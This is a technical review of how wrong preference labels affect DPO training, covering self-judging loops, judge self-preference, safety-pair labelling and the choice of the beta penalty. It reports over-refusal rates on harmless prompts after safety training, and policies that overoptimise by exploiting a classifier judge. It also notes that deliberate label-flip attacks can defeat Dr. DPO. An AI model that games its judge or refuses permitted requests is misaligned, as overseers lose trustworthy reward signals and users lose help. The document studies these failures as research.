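Majority voting fails when the policy's most common answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this error from bad luck in sampling. They work with the case of two possible answers, where $\rho$ is the chance that a single sample is right. The chance that the majority of $m$ samples differs from the policy's most common answer is at most

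$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

so it shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. If $\rho$ is 0.6, the vote is wrong 27% of the time with 9 samples, about 12% with 33 and about 5% with 65. If $\rho$ is 0.4, the figures are 73%, 88% and 95%. Extra samples make the good label safer and the bad one more certain.

One cannot tell from the votes which case a problem belongs to, since a 60% share looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong. The loss proposed by Wang and colleagues therefore deals only with sampling luck, by making more cautious updates on prompts where the vote is split.

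Outside evidence can change the vote's outcome. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a second model turn the reasoning in each solution into a short program, run it, and compare the result with the solution's answer. Solutions that passed received extra votes. Suppose 30 samples give a wrong answer and 20 give the right one, and each verified sample counts as three votes. If 12 of the right samples and 2 of the wrong ones pass, the right answer wins by 44 votes to 34.

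Wrong majorities became much more common as problems got harder, and the check helped most on the harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained with reinforcement learning on the votes, scored 95.0% on the easiest level of MATH-500 without the check and 95.2% with it. The check raised its score from 47.0% to 49.0% on the hardest level, and from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, a harder competition. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises most remedies for treating a wrong majority as a fixed property of a problem, when the votes can also get worse during training.

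### A judge's preference for its own answers

The usual measure of self-preference is how often a judge votes for its own answer when the other one is better. But a judge that cannot solve the problem may vote for any wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control. They replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model, kept the better answer the same, and measured the vote again. Only the difference between the two votes counts as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons reproducing four earlier studies, 10.4% of the self-preference measured without the control remained.

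| Judge and task | Vote share for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general requests | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general requests | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-500 | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The smallest judge in the table votes almost at random and has no self-preference. The remaining self-preference is often larger in large models, though the figure for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 problems. Asking the judge to reason before voting did not reliably reduce it.

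These experiments compare a judge's answers with those of other models. In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes both answers, so the bias can affect the label only through a preference for a style. *Beyond the Surface* found that response style and the data used in the judge's later training both influence the bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, and other work in which judges favoured models that behave like them. If familiarity is the cause, a policy that judges its own candidates will tend to choose the most typical one. Training would then make the typical answer even more probable and later candidates less varied. None of these studies measured the effect between two answers by the same model, so its size in the loop is unknown.

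### Mistakes that the writer and the judge share

The control removed 90% of the apparent self-preference, but that 90% is still label error. It comes from questions that the judge had answered worse than its rival. On the MATH-500 problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed, it gave its own wrong answer 49.7% of the vote against a right one, and another model's wrong answer about 40%, so its labels on these problems were not much better than coin flips.

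In a self-rewarding loop, the label errors are concentrated on the prompts where the policy has most to learn. High average accuracy can hide this. If a judge labels 95% of pairs correctly on the four fifths of prompts that the policy handles well, and 55% on the rest, its overall accuracy is 87%. Many of the easy prompts will have equally good candidates, which teach the policy little, so the judge's accuracy on useful pairs is lower than 87%.

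When a model has learned a false claim, its preference labels on that point are less accurate than chance, because the same error affects both its answers and its judgements. If it has learned that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, most of its candidates will repeat this, and as a judge it will give a lower score to the one that denies it. The score gap may be wide and repeated judgements may agree, so neither requiring a minimum gap nor averaging the scores would catch the error.

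Judges can also give a solution undeserved credit because its argument takes a familiar form. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compared model judges on research-level mathematics with a method that scores a solution by its consequences and marks down reasoning that nobody could reconstruct. As a judge, Qwen3-235B scored 90% of the correct model-written solutions above its average for the question, compared with 52% for the consequence-based method. For correct solutions written by people, the consequence-based method scored the larger share above average. It scored only 8% to 14% of wrong solutions above average, and the judges scored more of them that high. Of 112 wrong solutions, 80 compressed the argument without justification, which apparently made them look convincing.

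Using a different model as the judge removes the errors that only the policy would make, but not those that both models share. Models trained on similar data probably share many errors.

### Two labellers for the same safety pairs

Safety preference pairs are hard for a judge to label because the better answer is sometimes a refusal. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) compared two ways of labelling these pairs with one model, Llama-3.3-70B.

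In the rule-based method, Llama only fills in a form. It names the topic of the prompt and answers nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the request asks for explicit steps and whether the response is a refusal. Eight rules then turn the form into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the higher-ranked verdict is preferred. A reader who disputes a label can trace it to a particular entry or rule. In the other method, Llama reads a short description of the same rules and gives a verdict in a single step.

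Both methods labelled 443 pairs of answers from another model, Qwen3.5-9B. They agreed on 350 labels and gave opposite ones on 93, or 21%.

| Chosen over rejected | Pairs under the rules | Pairs under the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful compliance over unjustified refusal | 357 | 124 |
| Helpful compliance over justified refusal | 0 | 295 |
| Justified refusal over harmful compliance | 84 | 8 |
| Other combinations | 2 | 16 |

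The judge considered far more refusals justified than the rules did, but it usually ranked the other answer even higher, so on many pairs it gave the same label as the rules for a different reason. The two methods disagreed where the rules classified an answer as harmful. The rules preferred a refusal to a harmful answer in 84 pairs, while the judge did so in only 8.

Lyu and Rahmani then trained Gemma-4-12B with DPO on each set of labels, using a beta of 0.1 and five random seeds. They counted refusals on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and on 655 toxic prompts. The untrained model refused 45.2% of the harmless prompts. It refused 40.5% after training on the rule-based labels and 45.6% after training on the judge's labels. The untrained model refused 86.1% of the toxic prompts. The two trained models refused 85.0% and 84.8%, and the difference between them was within the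 variation between seeds.

The model trained on the judge's labels refused more harmless requests than the one trained on the rule-based labels, even though the judge's labels favoured a helpful answer in more pairs (430, against 357). One possible explanation is that a model can fit nearly one-sided labels by learning any feature that separates the refusals from the answers in these particular pairs. It has to take account of the request to fit labels that sometimes favour a refusal.

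An earlier version of the rule-based method had another systematic error, in which the response influenced how Llama read the prompt. Llama read the prompt again with each response, and in 291 of 481 pairs it described the same prompt differently for the two responses. In 187 of those pairs, it named different topics. Having Llama read the prompt once, without a response, reversed 65 of the 465 labels that the rules still produced. A model trained on the new labels refused 40.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 43.8% for one trained on the old labels. The instructions to Llama also changed slightly between the versions, so the single reading may not account for the whole difference.

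Neither set of labels is ground truth. As a check, six people annotated 200 prompts, and Llama agreed with them on whether a request asks for explicit steps in 139 of 182 cases. In the other 43, Llama wrongly marked the request as asking for steps. This answer seldom decides a label alone, because a related question about methods usually leads to the same verdict. The choice of model matters more. Using GLM-4.5-Air instead of Llama to describe the prompts reversed 46 of the 465 labels and removed the label from another 10 pairs.

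The comparison also favours the rules in one respect, because Lyu and Rahmani took the pairs from those the rule-based method had selected. They detected refusals by matching phrases in the first 400 characters of each response, so the lower refusal rate does not show that the answers were helpful or safe.

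## How strong the penalty for change should be when labels are wrong

Every labeller described so far makes mistakes, and some of these mistakes remain in the training data after selection. Raising beta makes the policy move less to fit any one label, but experiments have given mixed results on whether this helps. In some, a larger beta rescued training on unreliable labels, while in others it made no difference or did harm. Much of this variation seems to depend on whether the errors are random or systematic, because beta affects the two differently.

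### Where the average loss is lowest

Suppose one of two answers is better, and a labeller with error rate $e$ marks the worse one as chosen in a fraction $e$ of attempts. If the policy trained on many independent labels for this pair, its average loss would be

$$-(1-e)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) \;-\; e\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the margin in favour of the better answer. This is the softened-label loss again, except that real errors in the data take the place of an assumed error rate. Its slope is $\beta\,(\sigma(\beta\Delta)-(1-e))$, which is zero where the preference probability equals $1-e$. The best margin is therefore

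$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

| Error rate | Best margin, beta 0.1 | Best margin, beta 0.5 | Best margin, beta 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.0 | 4.4 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| 40% | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When 20% of labels are wrong, right labels outnumber wrong ones four to one, so the policy at first moves towards the better answer. As it moves, the DPO loss gives less weight to labels the policy already fits and more to those it contradicts. With a beta of 0.1, each wrong label has four times the weight of a right one at a margin of 13.9, and the two groups cancel out. With a beta of 0.5, this happens at a margin of 2.8.

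Raising beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model but does not change the direction in which it moves. If the labels favour the better of two answers by four to one, and the reference model gives both the same probability, then the policy that minimises the loss favours the better answer by about a million to one with a beta of 0.1, 16 to one with a beta of 0.5, and four to one with a beta of 1.

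Random label errors also restrain the policy without any change to beta. At a beta of 0.1, raising the error rate from 10% to 40% cuts the best margin from 22.0 to 4.1. So there is no obvious need to add restraint by hand, as long as the policy averages over many labels.

### Pairs with a single label

In the training loop, a pair usually has only one label. If that label is wrong, no correct label for the same pair offsets it. The loss on the pair keeps falling as the policy moves further towards the worse answer, so no finite margin minimises the loss.

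What ends the movement is the end of useful training. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that a pair stops having any effect once its weight in the gradient falls to some small tolerance $\tau$, which stands for the limited number of steps, the shrinking learning rate and the randomness of the updates. Setting the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ equal to $\tau$ gives the margin at which the pair stops mattering:

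$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

With a tolerance of 0.001, this margin is 46 for a beta of 0.1 and 12.4 for a beta of 0.5. The policy would reach that margin on a correctly labelled pair and move equally far in the wrong direction on a mislabelled one. Both margins are more than three times the best margin for labels with a 20% error rate.

Averaging can still happen across pairs. Suppose one answer in each of 1,000 pairs explains its technical terms and the other does not, and 800 of the labels favour the answer that does. If the policy learns a habit of explaining terms, it is in effect training on 1,000 labels of the same comparison, and the 200 errors hold it back in the way described above. If it instead memorises each pair separately, it learns 800 right preferences and 200 wrong ones. Neural networks tend to learn shared patterns before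 they memorise exceptions, so many passes over the same pairs probably make random errors more harmful.

### Errors that favour a feature

The calculation so far assumes that the labeller is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is better. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a more general model with a separate error rate for each direction. Let $\eta$ be the chance that an error-free label favours the first answer. If the labeller reverses a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of the labels that should favour the first answer and $\varepsilon_1$ of those that should favour the second, the first answer wins with probability

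$$q = (1-\varepsilon_0)\,\eta + \varepsilon_1(1-\eta)$$

and the average loss is lowest where $\beta\Delta = \log(q/(1-q))$.

Suppose error-free labels would favour a short answer over a long one 70% of the time ($\eta = 0.7$), but a judge biased towards length reverses 60% of the labels that should favour the short answer and only 5% of those that should favour the long one. The short answer then wins 29.5% of the comparisons ($q = 0.295$). The best margin in its favour is −8.7 with a beta of 0.1 and −1.7 with a beta of 0.5, and the policy learns to prefer the long answer at every beta. This reversal cannot happen when the two error rates are equal and below 50%, because $q$ then stays on the same side of one half as $\eta$.

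A larger beta does not correct the bias, but it does limit how far the policy follows it.

### Injected errors in summaries and dialogues

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, studied label errors by adding them on purpose. They trained T5-Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to respond helpfully in dialogues. The starting model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. A reward model with 11 billion parameters, fitted to human preferences, defined which answer was really better. The researchers then corrupted its labels in one of three ways:

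- reversing each label with a fixed probability
- drawing labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so that errors are more likely when the two rewards are close
- adding normally distributed noise to each reward before comparing them

The win rate here is how often the model's answer had a higher true reward than the starting model's after one run of DPO with a beta of 0.5. When the label error rate was below 30%, a further 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training was still worthwhile at an error rate of 45%, with a win rate above 50%, but completely random labels made the model worse than it was at the start. At the same error rate, the three types of error did similar harm.

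The formula for the best margin fits this pattern. With a beta of 0.5, the best margin is still 1.7 at a 30% error rate, which multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about five. The remaining margin disappears as the error rate rises from 40% to 50%.

Real labels often have error rates not far below the steep part of the curve. Gao and colleagues collected published error rates of 19% to 37% for crowdworkers and 15% to 34% for language model judges on MT-Bench, and 21% to 27% for reward models on Reddit summaries. On one of Meta's datasets, a language model judge was wrong about 41% of the time. These rates are for ordinary pairs, before any selection for a wide score gap.

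Raising beta above 0.5 did not reduce the harm from errors, and on summaries it sometimes lowered the win rate further. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly did harm. Both results are expected if the errors are random, because stronger regularisation then reduces useful learning as well as learning from the errors.

Filtering worked better for two of the three error types. Gao and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in true reward within each pair to a confidence, and dropped pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which requires a reward difference of at least 1.4, removed more than half of the pairs. It still improved the results consistently for the Bradley-Terry errors and the noisy rewards, because most of those errors occur in pairs with similar rewards. At an average error rate of 20% on summaries,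 their Bradley-Terry labeller is wrong 42% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.3, but only 3% of the time when they differ by 3. Fixed-probability errors are equally common at every reward difference, so filtering left the error rate unchanged and did not help. A threshold of 0.99 removed too much data in every case.

The best-against-worst rule already does some of this filtering. But Gao and colleagues computed confidence from the uncorrupted reward, which isn't available in a real training loop. If a judge scores an answer too high, the confidence computed from its scores will also be too high.

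As in the loop, the model wrote all the answers in this experiment. However, the labels were unlike self-generated ones, because none of the three error types depends on a feature such as length or style. There was also only one round, so errors could not influence later candidates.

### Small models supervising larger ones

Experiments published in 2025 with *iterative label refinement*, an alternative to DPO, suggest the opposite. The team used small models as unreliable supervisors of larger ones, instead of injecting errors. In the main example, Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B on GSM8K. The team fine-tuned one copy of Gemma to write solutions and used these flawed solutions as supervised training data for Mistral. They trained another copy as a classifier that compares two solutions, teaching it to tell reference solutions from worse ones written by half-trained versions of Gemma.

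The team then trained the larger model with four rounds of DPO on pairs of its own solutions, using labels from the classifier. For comparison, they repeated the training with labels based on the answer key, and again with half the labels from each source. They varied beta from about 0.1 to 10.

With labels from the answer key, smaller values of beta gave larger gains. With labels from the classifier, a small beta made the model less accurate than it had been before DPO, and only a narrow range of larger values improved it. The mixed labels gave results in between. The team attributes the losses to overoptimisation, in which the policy's solutions are rated higher by the classifier while actually getting worse.

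Another comparison, after a single round, used betas of 0.03, 0.3 and 3. With correct labels, models with a larger KL divergence from their starting point were more accurate. With the classifier's labels, a small beta led to overoptimisation, and a large one allowed little useful change.

No value of beta therefore suits a weak starting model. The model had learned the small model's mistakes and needed to change a lot to unlearn them, but because the labels were unreliable, it also needed a beta that kept it near where it started. In all four settings the team tried, which also included database queries and safe instruction following, DPO improved the model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. DPO did improve the same starting model when the team used the answer key to label pairs, so the weak start alone was not the obstacle.

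These labels are closer to those of a self-rewarding loop, because a language model produced them and its mistakes are likely to follow features of the text. But the supervisor was a separate, fixed model, whereas a self-judge changes with the policy. The policy was also larger than its supervisor and could sometimes be right where the supervisor was wrong. A self-judge is more likely to share the policy's mistakes, so these results could understate how strong a penalty self-generated labels require.

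### Refining the demonstrations instead

Iterative label refinement uses the same unreliable comparisons to improve the supervised training data, and never trains on preference pairs. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations, meaning the prompts and their example answers, into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half.
3. Have each model write a new answer to every prompt in the half it did not train on.
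4. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the existing answer if the new one wins.
5. Train a new model on the updated demonstrations, starting again from the base model.

The swap between halves matters because a model tends to reproduce mistakes it has memorised from its training data. On prompts it had not seen, the larger model's answers were often better than the demonstrations it had learned from. The method also replaces at most 15% of the answers per round, prioritising the replacements the supervisor is most confident in, and ignores new answers that are too similar to the old ones.

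Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 demonstrations change in a round, and 70% of those changes replace a wrong answer with a right one while the rest do the reverse. The 1,050 corrections and 450 new errors raise the share of correct demonstrations by 6 points. Each error adds one bad demonstration, and the supervised loss stops pushing the model once it has learned to imitate that demonstration, whereas DPO keeps widening the margin on a wrong pair. Because each model is trained afresh from the base model, it can also end up far from the previous one even if the comparisons didn't directly push it there.

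The method can make the demonstrations worse even when the supervisor is right more than half the time. If the supervisor is right in 70% of the comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one, but the existing answer is the right one in 80% of them, the supervisor accepts corrections in 14% of these comparisons (0.2 × 0.7) and new errors in 24% (0.8 × 0.3). The new answers also have to be right often enough, which becomes harder as the demonstrations improve.

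Label refinement beat DPO in all four settings, and in a test of instruction following where the supervisors were people working under time pressure. The differences are small in absolute terms. For the 7B model on GSM8K, all the accuracies lie between about 35% and 39%, and for a 70B model between about 66% and 72%. The published script for the DPO run on GSM8K sets beta to 0.1, close to the low end of the range the team explored, so a better value might have narrowed the gap.

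The method requires an initial set of demonstrations and three supervised training runs per round. It also only partly repairs the data, so models trained on the refined demonstrations still imitate the remaining errors. With the unreliable supervisor, these models performed well below a model trained on correct solutions. In a self-rewarding loop, the policy would have to judge its own replacements, and it would often keep mistakes that it judged correct.

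### A poor reference model and reversed labels

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, treat a poor reference model and reversed labels as separate problems. For the first, they recommend a smaller beta. A policy that starts from a bad model has to move further to become a good one, and for a given distance $d$, measured as KL divergence, they derive the best coefficient as

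$$\beta^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2d}}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the reward among the reference model's answers. If the policy has to go four times as far, beta should be half as large.

They tested this by lowering the quality of the supervised training data used before DPO while keeping the preference pairs the same. In the task of writing positive film reviews, a beta of 0.01 worked better than 0.1 when all the supervised data was low quality. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, they mixed rejected answers into the supervised data, and the best beta fell as the share of rejected answers rose.

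Changing beta did not solve the second problem. When Wu and colleagues reversed 40% of the preference labels at random, the model performed worse than it had with the original labels, even at a lower beta. With 10% or 30% of the labels reversed, the policy also moved away from the reference model more slowly over one pass through the data. This fits the earlier calculation, in which random errors slow this movement at any fixed beta.

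They therefore introduced a second coefficient, $\beta'$, that controls how much each pair counts. Their loss, Dr. DPO (distributionally robustifying DPO), is

$$-\beta'\log\,\mathbb{E}\left[p^{\,1/\beta'}\right], \qquad p=\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

where the average runs over the pairs and $p$ is the probability that the policy assigns to a pair's label. In the gradient, each pair's usual DPO weight gets an extra factor proportional to $p^{1/\beta'}$, so labels that the policy finds implausible count for less.

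In the worked pair from the introduction, plain DPO gives the reversed label about 1.6 times the weight of the right one. With the default $\beta'$ of 1, the extra factor makes the two weights equal. With a $\beta'$ of 0.5, the reversed label gets about 0.6 times the weight of the right one.

The following results are for Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on the Anthropic dialogues. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the implicit reward ranks the same way people did. The win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to the chosen answer in the dataset.

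| Labels reversed | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, Dr. DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 58.8% | 49.0% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO is better than DPO throughout, but its accuracy still drops by 7.4 points when 40% of the labels are reversed, compared with 8.4 for DPO. Most of its advantage is present without any added errors, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the original dataset already contains wrong labels. The win rates are harder to interpret, since Dr. DPO apparently did better with 40% of the labels reversed than with none. Errors are unlikely to have helped, so at least one of these two win rates probably reflects something other than resistance to errors. At 40%, the KL divergence from the reference model was about the same for both methods, so Dr. DPO did not gain by moving further from that model.

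Dr. DPO's extra factor relies on the policy to distinguish wrong labels from right ones. At the start of training, every pair has a preference probability of 0.5, so all pairs count equally. Later, the method gives less weight to any label that contradicts the policy's preference, whether the label is right or wrong, much as SeRA drops such pairs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out that deliberately chosen errors can defeat the method, because fitting them makes the opposing correct labels harder to fit. A consistent bias in a judge could do the same. If the policy has learned to prefer long answers, Dr. DPO gives more weight to mislabelled pairs that favour the longer answer and less to correctly labelled pairs that favour the shorter one.

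Other losses with similar names treat errors in the opposite way. KLDPO is meant for cases where the people whose preferences the model has to satisfy change. It gives more weight to pairs with an above-average loss, so that they don't have too little influence on training. If a batch contained only the worked pair, once with the right label and once with the label reversed, the version tested in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* would give the reversed copy the maximum weight of 10 and the correct copy a weight below 0.01.

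The experiments on Dr. DPO used a fixed dataset whose answers and labels did not come from the model being trained. They show how randomly reversing preference labels affects training, but do not test a judge whose errors depend on patterns in that model's outputs.

### The two roles of beta

A larger beta makes the policy stop at a smaller margin, but it also multiplies the gradient, so the policy takes larger steps. This makes experiments like these harder to compare.

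Kruzhilov separated the two roles by training Qwen3-4B with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The size of the first gradient was proportional to beta, to within about 2%, over a twentyfold range. The final KL divergence from the reference model rose and then fell as beta increased. The policy hardly moved at the smallest values, while the divergence was 0.83 per token at a beta of 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01.

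His formula for the stopping margin explains this rise and fall. If beta is no more than twice the tolerance $\tau$, each pair's weight is negligible from the start, and the model learns nothing. The margin is largest when beta is about 4.6 times the tolerance, and it declines as beta increases further. With a tolerance of 0.001, the margin peaks at a beta of about 0.0046, far below the usual 0.1.

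Most developers use an optimiser such as AdamW, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. A factor that multiplies every gradient therefore cancels out, unless the gradients are so small that the optimiser's stabilising constant dominates. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation is almost complete for betas between 0.01 and 0.2. In that range, beta mainly affects where the policy stops changing.

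The training loss is a poor guide to which beta is best. It depends only on the product of beta and the margin, so doubling the margin and halving beta leaves the loss unchanged. In one comparison, two runs had nearly identical validation losses, but one had moved about three times as far from the reference model in KL divergence, and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points.

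Dividing the loss by beta removes the factor from the gradient, and subtracting a constant makes the loss zero at the start of training:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}$$

Every pair now starts with a weight of one half, whatever beta is. Neither change moves the minimum, so the best margins under random errors stay the same. With the learning rate adjusted to match, this loss gave almost the same results as ordinary DPO, as expected. Kruzhilov did not test it on wrong labels, but it is useful here because a sweep over beta would no longer also change the step size.

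### Why the experiments disagree

The type of label error best explains whether changing beta helps. Gao et al. and Wu et al. used errors unrelated to features of the answers, and changing beta did not repair the damage. A larger beta did help in the label refinement experiments, where the errors came from a trained classifier.

Whether a stronger penalty helps depends on the kind and size of the classifier's errors. Suppose that moving a distance $x$ towards what the classifier rewards improves the answers by $x$, but also worsens them by $0.05x^2$ because the policy picks up features that the classifier overrates. The net gain peaks at 5 when $x$ is 10, and falls back to zero at 20. If the current beta takes the policy to 20, doubling it halves the distance and raises the gain from 0 to 5. With a much better classifier, the harm might be only $0.005x^2$. The gain at 20 is then 18, and doubling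 beta reduces it to 9.5. Purely random errors do no such harm, so moving less only reduces the gain, unless the policy has begun to memorise individual pairs.

Nobody has shown directly that systematic errors caused the overoptimisation in the label refinement experiments. The team did not report which features misled the classifier. A clearer test would be to take the labels from the answer key, reverse them at random until their error rate matched the classifier's, and repeat the sweep over beta. If a small beta then did no harm, the type of error would be the cause.

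The quality of the starting model alone cannot explain the disagreement. The starting models in the label refinement experiments were worse than those of Gao and colleagues because they had learned from flawed demonstrations. According to Wu and colleagues, a worse starting model calls for a smaller beta, yet the label refinement team needed a larger one. When they trained the same starting models on labels from the answer key, a small beta worked best. The weak starting models explain why a large beta did so much harm, but not why a small one failed without the answer key's labels.

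The range of beta probably explains some of the difference. Gao and colleagues tested beta only from 0.5 upwards, so if weak regularisation does most of its damage below 0.5, they would not have seen it. The label refinement team went down to 0.1 in one comparison and 0.03 in another. A collapse at a very small beta does not prove that the labels are bad, because it can also happen without any added errors. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports that standard DPO did best at a beta of about 0.02 and deteriorated sharply below that. A version that reduces the push against tokens in the rejected answer when that push would also harm the chosen one kept improving down to 0.002. In the label refinement experiments, the runs with correct labels did not collapse over the same range of beta, which helps to rule out a small beta alone as the cause.

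Values of beta are also hard to compare between tasks, because the margin sums per-token differences over the whole answer. A margin of 2.8 corresponds to an average difference of 0.07 per token in a 40-token summary but only 0.007 in a 400-token answer. The same beta therefore allows less change per token in long answers, so a setting that suits summaries may be too strict for essays.

The learning rate is a less likely cause. An adaptive optimiser largely cancels the effect of beta on the size of the early steps, and the beta values in these experiments were far above those at which this cancellation fails. A low learning rate could still hide the effect of beta by keeping the policy from reaching the margin at which beta would stop it. But Gao and colleagues found that a larger beta sometimes lowered the win rate, so beta did affect their results.

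Longer training gives the policy more time to exploit a judge. The label refinement team trained for four rounds in their main sweep over beta, and Gao and colleagues trained for one run. Overoptimisation also appeared after a single round when beta was small, so it did not require more rounds. More rounds can still add to the total change in a policy, even if the change in each round looks modest.

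### When the model judges its own answers

*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on self-generated labels. In it, a model judged its own solutions to form the preference pairs. With a beta of 0.1, the trained model solved 5.06% of the test problems on the first attempt. The researchers also tried betas of 0.3, 0.5, 2 and 5, and the best result was 13.56%, with a beta of 5. Supervised training still did better than every DPO run.

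The researchers suspect that the judge could not meaningfully distinguish the chosen solutions from the rejected ones, and that many labels were therefore close to arbitrary. In that case, the best margin is close to zero, and a larger beta may have helped mainly by reducing the damage from those labels. Beta may not account for all of the improvement, because the best run also used a particular learning rate and four passes through the data, and the researchers were looking for any stable configuration.

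Supervised training depends less on such labels because it never trains the model against a rejected solution, so an arbitrary choice between two acceptable solutions does little harm. In the label refinement work, supervised training on unreliable demonstrations still improved on the supervisor, while DPO on unreliable comparisons added little.

Self-generated labels therefore seem to need a larger beta than labels from an answer key. Early work used a beta of 0.1 for both, with Yuan and colleagues applying it to self-judged pairs and Pang and colleagues to pairs labelled with an answer key. But the 2026 result comes from one model and one type of task, and does not show that a beta of 5 would suit a chat assistant whose judge is right most of the time.

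### A different beta for each pair

A single beta applies the same penalty strength to pairs with confident labels and pairs with doubtful ones. *SP^2DPO* (2026) proposes setting beta for each pair, according to what kind of preference the label expresses and how reliable it is. For example, a pair whose label is right 90% of the time has a best margin of 22.0 with a beta of 0.1, while a pair whose label is right only 60% of the time has a best margin of 0.8 with a beta of 0.5.

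Beta affects both a pair's best margin and its weight in the gradient. At the start of training, a pair's gradient weight is half its beta. The doubtful pair above would therefore have five times the weight of the reliable one before the policy has learned anything that could contradict the doubtful label. An adaptive optimiser does not correct this, because it rescales the combined gradient of the batch rather than each pair's gradient separately. Dividing each pair's loss by its own beta gives both pairs the same initial weight and leaves their best margins unchanged.

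## Losses corrected for an assumed error rate

Beta restrains the policy on every pair, whether the label is right or wrong. Developers who can estimate the error rate can instead build it into the loss. Label smoothing and robust DPO both do this, but smoothing makes the policy stop separating the two responses in each pair sooner, while robust DPO makes it separate them more strongly.

### Two corrections for the same error rate

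Let $\mathcal{L}_+$ be the DPO loss of a pair as labelled, $\mathcal{L}_-$ its loss with the label reversed, and $\varepsilon$ the assumed share of wrong labels. Label smoothing is the softened-label loss from the introduction. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed it in 2023 as conservative DPO. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it, and rescale the result:

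$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_+ + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_-, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_+ - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_-}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The example pair from the introduction has a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 5, which gives a loss of 0.474 as labelled and 0.974 with the label reversed. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, the smoothed loss is 0.8 × 0.474 + 0.2 × 0.974 = 0.574, and the robust loss is (0.8 × 0.474 − 0.2 × 0.974) / 0.6 = 0.307.

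The 0.574 is the expected DPO loss if this label has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The 0.307 is the robust DPO loss, which is meaningful only as part of an average. If the labeller had reversed this pair, the robust loss would have been 1.141. For a labeller who is wrong one time in five, the average robust loss is 0.8 × 0.307 + 0.2 × 1.141 = 0.474, which equals the DPO loss on the correct label. Over many labels, robust DPO therefore estimates the loss that clean labels would have given.

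### What happens on a single pair

The reversed loss always exceeds the loss as labelled by $\beta\Delta$, so both formulas simplify:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \mathcal{L}_+ + \varepsilon\beta\Delta, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \mathcal{L}_+ - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\beta\Delta$$

As the margin grows, $\mathcal{L}_+$ shrinks towards zero and the other term dominates. With smoothing, that term increases with the margin, so the loss has a minimum, here at a margin of 13.9. In robust DPO the term is subtracted, so the loss becomes negative and falls without limit. It is −1.66 at a margin of 50 and −3.33 at 100.

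The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up, for a beta of 0.1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2.

| Margin | Plain DPO | Smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| 13.9 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.053 |
| 50 | 0.001 | −0.019 | 0.034 |

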